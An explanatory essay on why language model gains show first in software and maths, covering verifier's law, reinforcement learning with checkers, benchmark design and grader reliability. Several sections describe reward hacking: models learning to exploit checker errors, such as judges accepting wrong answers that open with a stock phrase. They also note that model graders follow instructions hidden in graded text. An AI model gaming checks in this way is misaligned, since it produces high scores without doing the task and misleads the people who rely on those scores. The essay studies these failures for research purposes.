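# Why language model progress shows first in software and mathematics, and how measurement shapes who notices it

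## What it takes to tell that a model has improved at a task

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. After further training, it can answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models. Language models' progress has been easiest to see in programming and mathematics, and people who work in those fields tend to rate it far higher than other people do.

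In 2026 both groups had good evidence for their view. Early in the year a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) then assembled 1,145 questions with similar traps, including one about carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They selected questions that made a model fail, so the result is evidence of a weakness but doesn't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes in ordinary use.

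In May, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from another programming language into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. He would have expected a small team of engineers to need a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this was not an independent test, and he supervised the model for most of the 11 days. His confidence in the result came largely from a test suite with a million checks, which could run on both the old code and the new. At first he did not expect the attempt to work, but he changed his mind a few days in, when a high share of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the new code matched the original.

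Nobody has a suite like that for a legal memo.

### Agents, benchmarks and checkers

Sumner used Claude as an agent, a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The agent opens a file, edits it, runs a command, reads the output and carries on. Its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, was Claude Code, another Anthropic product.

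Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real Python projects. As Brand and Denain of the research organisation Epoch AI describe it, the model gets a code base and a description of a problem, and must change the code to resolve it. Unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, then determine whether the fix works. These tests are an example of a checker, a program or answer key that scores a result without human judgment.

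The human judgment in SWE-benchVerified came before scoring, when the problems were chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional developers screened each candidate problem for a clear description and fair tests. They also estimated that a fix would take under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 problems and over an hour for only 45. Epoch AI has since packaged the problems as container images, which include each project and everything it needs to run, so scoring requires no manual set-up.

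A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once every good model scores close to the maximum, a condition researchers call saturation. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed the top three models at 97.00%, 96.40% and 96.20%, a difference of four problems between first and third place. The company had stopped running the benchmark on new releases. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently, while the format of the tasks had no strong effect.

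### Ability, score and belief

A model's score can change while its ability stays the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. Performance improved significantly when it reran key models, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Brand and Denain also rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high, meaning that the problems may have been in the models' training data and the models may partly be reproducing memorised fixes.

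Scores can also understate ability. Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had gone along with an impossible request and asked it about the underlying fact without the misleading details. The model often had the common-sense knowledge it needed but had not applied it to the original request. That is still a failure for the person asking, but it is different from lacking the knowledge.

People's beliefs about models depend a good deal on which product they have tried. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most users would guess. His remark followed an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of two groups of users with very different views of the technology.

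### A bug fix and a legal memo

Suppose a company claims that its new model is better than the old one at fixing bugs and drafting legal memos. Checking the first claim takes a set of bugs with tests and some computing time. The tests run in minutes, and anyone who runs them again should get the same result. Checking the second claim requires people to read the memos, and readers disagree about which ones are better.

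Disagreement among graders is well documented for law exams. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. Although all the graders had the model solution, the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Averaging the grades of all 17 removed most of the noise and raised the reliability to .96, but this required every professor to read every essay.

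People find it easier to choose the better of two texts than to grade one, but they still disagree about which is better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected if both had chosen at random.

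*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave such comparisons a right answer by instructing one model to produce legal work at three levels of quality. When 51 practising lawyers compared the results in pairs, they preferred the higher-level version 66.9% of the time. The texts may explain some of the shortfall from 100%, since telling a model to be merely "good" does not guarantee a worse memo. When lawyers instead scored each text against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, the higher-level version scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and the scoring took more than twice as long.

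The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and they may have used length as a shortcut, since the better texts were usually longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which text was longer, and they estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This makes it hard to know what a two-minute judgment measures, though it doesn't prove bias, because a longer memo may really be more thorough.

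### The cost of noticing an improvement

The price of an answer can be worked out roughly. A judge sees one memo from the old model and one from the new, without knowing which is which, and picks the better. If the models are equally good, the new one wins half the time. If it is better, it wins at some higher rate, 50% plus d. Over n comparisons the observed rate will typically miss the true one by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. A common convention is to believe a difference once it reaches two standard errors, which here means d = 1/√n. Turned round, this gives

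n ≈ 1/d²

If the new model's memo is truly the better one in 60% of pairs, d is 0.1 and the answer takes about 100 comparisons.

That assumes judges never err. If each judge instead reports the true ordering only 70% of the time, the new model wins 42% of comparisons because its memo is better and the judge is right (0.6 × 0.7), and another 12% because its memo is worse and the judge is wrong (0.4 × 0.3), for a total of 54%. Its advantage shrinks from ten points to four, and the number of comparisons grows to 625. At half an hour each, they take over 300 hours of expert time. Yang and colleagues valued 242 hours of their lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $200 an hour. At that rate, comparing one pair of models on one kind of document would cost more than $60,000. Even with 625 comparisons, the result reaches the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because the measured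 win rate falls below 54% by chance as often as above it. Raising the chance of success to four in five takes roughly twice as many comparisons.

The 70% is an assumption, but agreement between judges gives a way to check it. If two judges are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, and they agree on a share A of the pairs, then

n ≈ 1 / ((2A − 1) × d²)

The two law graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs. Detecting the same 60/40 advantage with judges like them would take about 900 comparisons. Experts agreed more often in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, where they compared pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed 71% of the time, which lowers the number of comparisons needed to about 240. But each comparison took over an hour on average, so the total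 would still exceed 240 hours. And if judges share a bias, such as a preference for long memos, they will agree with each other more often than they are right, and extra comparisons won't correct the error.

Grading with a model is much cheaper than using human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for expert grading. Nagl lists known faults of model graders, including that they tend to favor long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

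### The time horizon

Software has a measure of progress that depends much less on such judgments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, then had each AI agent attempt each task about eight times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

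The calculation fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Each time t doubles, the odds of success (successes per failure) shrink by a factor of e^β.

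According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, β averaged roughly 0.6 on these tasks in 2025, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours therefore has odds of 1 to 1.8 on a 4-hour task, a success rate of about 35%. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, the task has to be about five times shorter than 2 hours, or 24 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. Epoch AI, which made a similar extrapolation from a 1-hour horizon and got less than a minute, notes that the data are too thin at such high success rates.

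A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the agent's chances on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knows the code well would often be faster. The measure can also saturate, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

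Kwa and colleagues timed people who spent a total of 2,529 hours on the tasks. Those times can be reused for every later model, whereas a panel of lawyers has to read each new model's work. The roughly 1,000 runs that METR needs for a new model should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. This is partly because software breaks and partly because people check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

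### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for why progress shows first in software and mathematics. One is that models really improve faster there, because the checks used to grade a model's attempts can also be used in training to choose which attempts to reinforce. Another is that models may be improving about as much at other work, and checkable work looks further ahead because it is more practical to measure. The last is that AI companies worked on software first because it had the data, paying customers and eager users, and that other fields will follow.

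## The view that checkable work improves faster because models can be trained on it

Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, published the best-known version of the training explanation in 2025. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts with tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku means trying many combinations of numbers, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Wei derives from this asymmetry what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

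Wei reasons that models learn faster when their work can be checked quickly and accurately. Training changes a neural network in many small steps, and a quick, accurate checker allows more steps and makes each one more informative. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the table applies them to four tasks. Two of these, an essay full of factual claims and a new diet, are his own examples of work that can take longer to check than to produce.

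| Property | Fixing a bug | Competition maths problem | Essay | Claim that a diet improves health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, where the tests cover what the user wants | Yes | Mostly for facts, much less for quality | Yes, but nobody knows the answer yet |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Seconds or minutes | Under a second, given the answer | Minutes or hours of reading | Years |
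| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, with more computers | Yes, with more computers | Only with more readers, or a model as grader | Only with more volunteers |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality closely | Depends on the tests | Yes for the answer, less so for the reasoning | No | Only in a large trial |
| Continuous reward: solutions have degrees of quality | Yes, the share of tests passed | No, only right or wrong | Yes, a grade, though an unreliable one | Yes, the size of the effect |

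The essay and the diet claim are hard to verify for different reasons. A trial could measure the diet's effect, but the main obstacle is time, because the trial would have to run for years. With the essay, the obstacle is that readers disagree, as the German law graders did. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text can be perfectly accurate. A clearer rubric may reduce the disagreement about essays.

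The competition problem scores well only because somebody has already solved it. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the answer key, checking a solution is almost as hard as producing one. Wei notes that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Verifiability depends on this earlier human work as well as on the task itself.

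Some problems can be scored without an answer key. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement without being given the best one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly generates and scores candidate solutions, works on problems of this kind. It only has to solve the given problem, whereas a model trained with answer keys has to apply what it learned to new problems. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore better evidence for the power of automated search than for the claim that training makes a model better at a whole field.

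Karpathy (2025) made a similar argument that November in *Verifiability*. He wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify, and neural networks automate what people can verify. He thinks of verifiability as the chance to practise, which requires that a model can start again and make many attempts, and that an automated process can reward each one. Jury trials don't meet the first condition, because a barrister can't argue the same case twice before the same jury. Automated checking can also be too slow for practice. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* that solvers and other checking software can be so fragile and expensive that even structured fields become hard to verify at scale.

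### How a model learns from a checker

Both arguments rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that uses a checker's results to decide which of a model's attempts to reinforce. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name with its Tülu 3 models in late 2024. The method became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) write in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that DeepSeek-R1 demonstrated the method could produce a leading model at relatively low cost. Karpathy called the method the year's new major stage of training in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes.

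Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of this training into four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. The checker scores every attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the worse-than-average ones less likely.

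The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, with a pass scoring 1 and a failure 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The adjustment applies to the whole text of an attempt, including any reasoning before the answer, so the model can learn useful methods that nobody demonstrated.

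If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The difficulty of the problem therefore matters a lot. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time will produce a group of attempts with no contrast about 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%, almost always because every attempt fails. If a model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that this training can strengthen ways of reasoning that a model already has but can't reliably add new ones.

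Partial credit helps with hard problems, which is one reason Wei is interested in continuous reward. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem with three tests, and one program passes two tests while the rest pass none. All-or-nothing scoring gives all eight the same score, so the model can't learn from them. If the score is the share of tests passed, the partly working program scores higher than the others and the model can learn from it.

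More recent training also covers work without an exact checker. Plesner and colleagues describe training in finance and law, where a model grades each attempt against a rubric, and methods that score intermediate steps as well as the final result. No checker yet works for every kind of task. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, an article on Karpathy's April 2026 account of two groups of users, mentions rumours that OpenAI had built a "universal verifier" but reports that nothing concrete had come of them.

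### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes even in mathematics. A simple program may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of one maths dataset in which more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct.

Random mistakes weaken the training signal by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. A good answer then earns 1 − e on average and a bad answer earns e. The gap between them is

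(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

A perfect checker accepts every good answer and no bad ones, so the gap between its two acceptance rates is 1. The gap falls to 0.8 if the checker misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and to 0.4 if it misjudges 30% of each. At 50% its verdicts carry no information, and above 50% the training favours bad answers. Cai and colleagues give a more general version, in which the checker accepts a share a of bad answers and rejects a share b of good ones, and the gap is 1 − a − b.

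Plesner and colleagues tested how much errors in the test results matter in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In some runs they inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Training with accurate results raised the model's score on a separate set of problems from 0.487 to 0.890. Inverting 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, although the expected signal was then only 40% of its full strength. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

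The separate set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers also kept a penalty for answers without a properly formatted code block, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the format. Still, the small losses fit the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which random errors slow learning without lowering the level the model eventually reaches, as long as the checker does better than chance.

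Other researchers are more concerned about errors. Plesner and colleagues mention a finding that Qwen models could improve at maths even with incorrect rewards. They also mention a rebuttal, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which argues that noise harms performance.

### How errors lead to reward hacking

A model can't learn to exploit a checker's purely random errors, because nothing in its answer makes them more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Training can reinforce that feature if the model can produce it.

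Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If such a judge grades eight wrong answers to a hard problem and accepts only one, because of its opening phrase, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than either correct answer received in the earlier example. The model then learns to use the phrase, whereas it would have learned nothing from this group if an accurate checker had rejected all eight answers.

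As the phrase becomes more common, the judge makes more mistakes, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. A test on ordinary answers before training could easily have missed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the typical sign of reward hacking as average reward rising while performance on the intended task falls.

Very simple checkers can be exploited in this way too. The one in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives full marks if the correct number appears anywhere in the output as a separate number. Taken literally, that rule would reward a response that listed every number from 0 to 999, if the answer was among them.

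A checker can also reject correct answers systematically. AI Engineer (2026) describes a business-software task whose checker accepted only one phone number format, although the instructions didn't specify one. A model trained on that task would be rewarded for the right number only if it also used the expected format.

Plesner and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with reward hacking when they replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a small judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but the small one accepted failures more often. The researchers ran each judge only once and did not establish what the model had learned to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found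 that systematic errors can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their pattern.

This complicates Wei's low-noise property. A checker that makes random errors 20% of the time may be good enough, but even a 1% error rate may ruin the training if the model can exploit the errors.

Mathematics has an unusually strong defence here. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". The remaining risk is that somebody translated the original question into the formal language incorrectly, in which case even a flawless proof is of little use.

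### Is checking really easier?

Wei acknowledges that checking is sometimes as hard as solving, as with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, and sometimes harder. Checking software can also be harder than one of his examples suggests. He writes that engineers take years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages. A security hole is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but to establish that there are none, a reviewer has to consider everything an attacker might try.

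Defenders of the argument can reply that customers can reject work that is hard to check and ask for a simpler program, or for a proof along with the code. People also find checks where there seemed to be none. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives this as a case where checking offers no shortcut. His method multiplies a random list of numbers by the original matrices in turn, and separately by the proposed product, then compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so a few repetitions are very unlikely to miss a mistake, and they take much less computation than redoing the multiplication.

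There is some evidence that checking an answer has the greatest advantage over finding one on hard tasks, where checking is most useful. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls models needed to find an answer on the web with how many they needed to verify one. Verifying took fewer calls on most tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

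Verifier's law predicts slow progress on tasks that are hard to check, so the existence of such tasks doesn't refute it. They are a problem for the view that all software work is verifiable. It is easy to check whether code passes a given set of tests but harder to check whether it is secure, so the law would predict faster progress on passing tests.

### What "proportional" might mean

Wei never defines units for verifiability or ease, so his law can't be proportional in the mathematical sense. Rad and colleagues supply one possible definition. In their simplified model of training, a checker's quality is the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts, which is again 1 − 2e for a checker with random error rate e. When the language model succeeds on half its attempts, learning speed is exactly proportional to that number, so a 10% error rate makes learning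 20% slower.

The same theory suggests that checker quality is often a minor factor. With a perfect checker, the speed of learning depends on the model's success rate s:

speed ∝ (s × (1 − s))^1.5

By this formula, learning is about 127 times slower at a success rate of 1% than at 50%. A model can therefore improve at very different rates on two tasks with equally good checkers because it starts better at one. Trainers can reduce the difference by starting with easier problems or giving partial credit, but someone has to find suitable problems.

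Factoring large numbers is a possible counterexample to Wei's prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A computer can quickly check a proposed pair of prime factors by multiplying them, but no known practical method can find the factors of a sufficiently large product. A model that guessed would fail on every attempt and learn nothing. Wei could answer that such a task isn't "possible to solve", but if the only sign that a task is possible is that an AI has solved it, the prediction can't be proved wrong. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives a rough date, saying that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years.

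### Fluent prose came first

Language models learned to write fluent prose before training with checkers became common. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could write short news articles that readers struggled to tell apart from human ones. It learned this in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. No checker graded its articles, and writing articles fits most of Wei's five properties poorly.

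One reply is that pre-training is also checkable. The text already contains the next word, so the training program can instantly score each prediction by how much probability the model gave that word. But this score measures how well the model predicts an existing article, not whether it can write a good one. Models can learn to predict legal memos in the same way. If that makes writing them verifiable, verifiability no longer explains why software is ahead.

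Karpathy's version of the argument deals with this better because he allows that a model can learn unverifiable tasks through generalisation or "weaker means like imitation". He claims only that verifiable tasks progress faster, possibly beyond the best human experts. On this view, imitation can make a model a competent writer because there are so many examples of competent writing, and practice with a checker matters most when the goal is to do better than the examples. But Karpathy doesn't measure how much weaker imitation is, and training with a checker relies on imitation, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there are any successes to reinforce.

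A shortage of training examples can also produce the uneven progress that verifier's law is meant to explain. *Asymmetry of Verification*, the investment firm Founder Collective's account of a talk Wei gave at Stanford, contrasts models' success at competition maths with their difficulty translating Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Tlingit translations are harder to check automatically than maths answers, but models also have very little Tlingit text to learn from.

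### The evidence from benchmarks

Wei's main evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. In the same passage, he says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of his properties, and that benchmarks without them "would struggle to become popular". This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because if researchers mostly build benchmarks from checkable tasks, the solved ones will mostly be checkable, whether or not checkability makes a task easier to learn.

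The dates also fit this view poorly. Wei's evidence covers a decade, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a major stage of language model training only in 2025, so models must have solved many of the earlier benchmarks by other means. A defender could answer that older methods also trained models on examples with known answers, so checkability may have helped in a different way.

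Training experiments are stronger evidence because they test the mechanism directly. Plesner and colleagues' model improved from 0.487 to 0.890 on problems it had not trained on, though some of the gain may have come from formatting. The argument still lacks a comparison in which similar models spend similar effort on checkable and uncheckable work, with an equally reliable measure of progress on both.

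## The view that checkable work looks further ahead because it is what gets measured

If software and other fields are not measured equally reliably, a gap between them could come from the tests as well as from the models. Epoch AI describes an exercise in which Tamay Besiroglu estimated what time horizon computers would have had in the early 1990s if researchers had measured progress by chess. His answer was hours or even days, although no computer at the time could write a passable business letter. His conversion of chess ratings into hours is speculative, but even a rough estimate shows how misleading a single field can be.

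The measurement explanation can mean cautiously that nobody knows how fast models are improving at the work benchmarks leave out, or more boldly that they are improving about as fast there as in software. Most of the evidence supports only the cautious claim.

### What designers choose and what they lose

People who build a benchmark want to run it on every new model, so they prefer tasks that are short, self-contained, cheap to run and easy to score automatically, and each of these preferences excludes some kind of work.

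Short tasks leave out jobs in which an early decision causes trouble much later, such as designing a building or running a department. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) estimated that most agents' tasks outside computing, business and office work involved no more than six steps.

A self-contained task includes all the information the model needs, which real work rarely does. One of Epoch AI's researchers went through his inbox to see why he still answered his emails himself. A model could easily write a reply to an email about a possible job, but it had no information about whether he wanted the job or when he was free to talk. Following up on a project depended on what he and a colleague had said in an earlier conversation. A benchmark could put these facts in the instructions, but it would then test only the writing,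 which models already do well.

Benchmarks need to be inexpensive, which rules out most tasks that need other people's time, so designers often invent a substitute. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 28.5% used only constructed tasks, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In one constructed task, the model reads made-up conversations and answers questions about what the speakers believe. This may reveal something about social understanding, but nobody in the conversation can misunderstand the model or lose patience with it.

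When most of a profession's work is hard to check, automatic scoring can also limit testing to the part that is easy to check. Some medical benchmarks, for example, consist of licensing exam questions with an answer key. A model could score higher on these without getting any better at finding out what a frightened patient hasn't said.

Designers have good reasons for these choices. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the practice to speech recognition and machine translation research in the 1980s. It was a response to criticism that attractive theories had distracted the field from performance. Competing teams used the same data, and a neutral referee scored their results. Researchers could then test an idea every hour instead of about twice a year. Replacing such scores with impressions would again let attractive theories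 distract researchers from performance.

### Benchmarks and the US labour market

Wang and colleagues measured how far agent benchmarks differ from the work people do. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks. GPT-5 matched each sampled task to entries in O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. The researchers compared the results with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations. When two people checked the matches for 90 tasks, agreement was about 90%.

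Computer and mathematical occupations dominated the benchmarks, though they account for only 7.6% of US employment. This is only partly because other occupations involve physical work. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. They put architecture and engineering at 71% digital, but it accounted for 0.7% of the examples. Legal work, at 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%, or fewer than 60 of 19,179 examples. The benchmarks also rarely tested interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

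Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. They inferred this motive from the pattern without asking the designers. The pattern might look much the same if designers had chosen fields to suit their customers, many of whom wanted help with software.

Their study covers only agent benchmarks, so it would exclude a set of legal questions that a model answers without using tools. In Bean and colleagues' broader collection, only 5.7% of benchmarks tested code generation, compared with 18.5% for reasoning. That collection comes from academic conference papers and ends in 2024, before many of the agent benchmarks appeared. Researchers test language models on much besides programming, although programming dominates the agent tests that people often cite as evidence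 of recent progress.

The imbalance in the tests can also lead to a real difference in ability. Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks influence which tasks developers use to train agents, and if a company trains on the kinds of work the benchmarks contain, its models will get better at that work. *How to game the METR plot* raises this concern about METR's time horizons, pointing out that only 14 of the original tasks took people one to four hours and that the likely topics were ones AI companies were already training for.

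### Construct validity

Even a benchmark with a good selection of tasks may fail to measure the ability it is named for. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly.

Raji and colleagues applied this criticism to AI benchmarks using a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room and a room for things you find on a wall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and is back outside. The researchers see the same mistake in the use of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. People treated both as measures of general ability, although their designers had built them largely from what was available.

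They conclude that no fixed dataset can measure general ability. Their objection applies less to a narrow test that closely resembles the job, such as transcribing recorded speech. Programming tests meet that standard fairly well. One of Bean and colleagues' examples of a complete real-world task is writing a database query that answers a question, which programmers do in their jobs. By contrast, anyone designing a test of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" must first define the word.

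To look for such problems systematically, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Just over half of the 445 papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the expected one, contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks, and human ratings in 13.0%.

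The choice of questions can also mislead. Designers used only readily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and relied partly on such data in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

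The review's own measurements are also uncertain, since judging a benchmark is hard to verify. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The finding that exact matching is far more common than human rating is reliable because the difference is so large, but the percentages for contested definitions are less certain.

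### When a steady gain looks like a jump

A scoring rule can also change when progress becomes visible. Before he formulated verifier's law, Jason Wei was the lead author of a well-known paper on sudden gains, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers another explanation, in which the model improves steadily and the scoring rule produces the jump.

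Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, then

chance of success = p²⁰

| Accuracy per step | Expected mistakes in 20 steps | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

When a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if all of them are correct, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% removes an average of two mistakes per task but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 95% to 99% removes less than one mistake and adds 46 points. Early gains are even harder to see on a small benchmark. With 50 such tasks, a model that is 80% accurate per step would score zero more often than not, and so appear to have no ability.

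Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using addition and multiplication problems. Arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits. When they gave the models more problems, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

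This matters for comparisons between fields because programs often have to be right in every part, while a memo with one weak paragraph only gets a somewhat lower grade. The same underlying improvement could therefore look like a breakthrough in programming and like gradual progress in law. The difference between 12% and 82% is still what matters to someone who needs a working program, so the breakthrough isn't necessarily an illusion.

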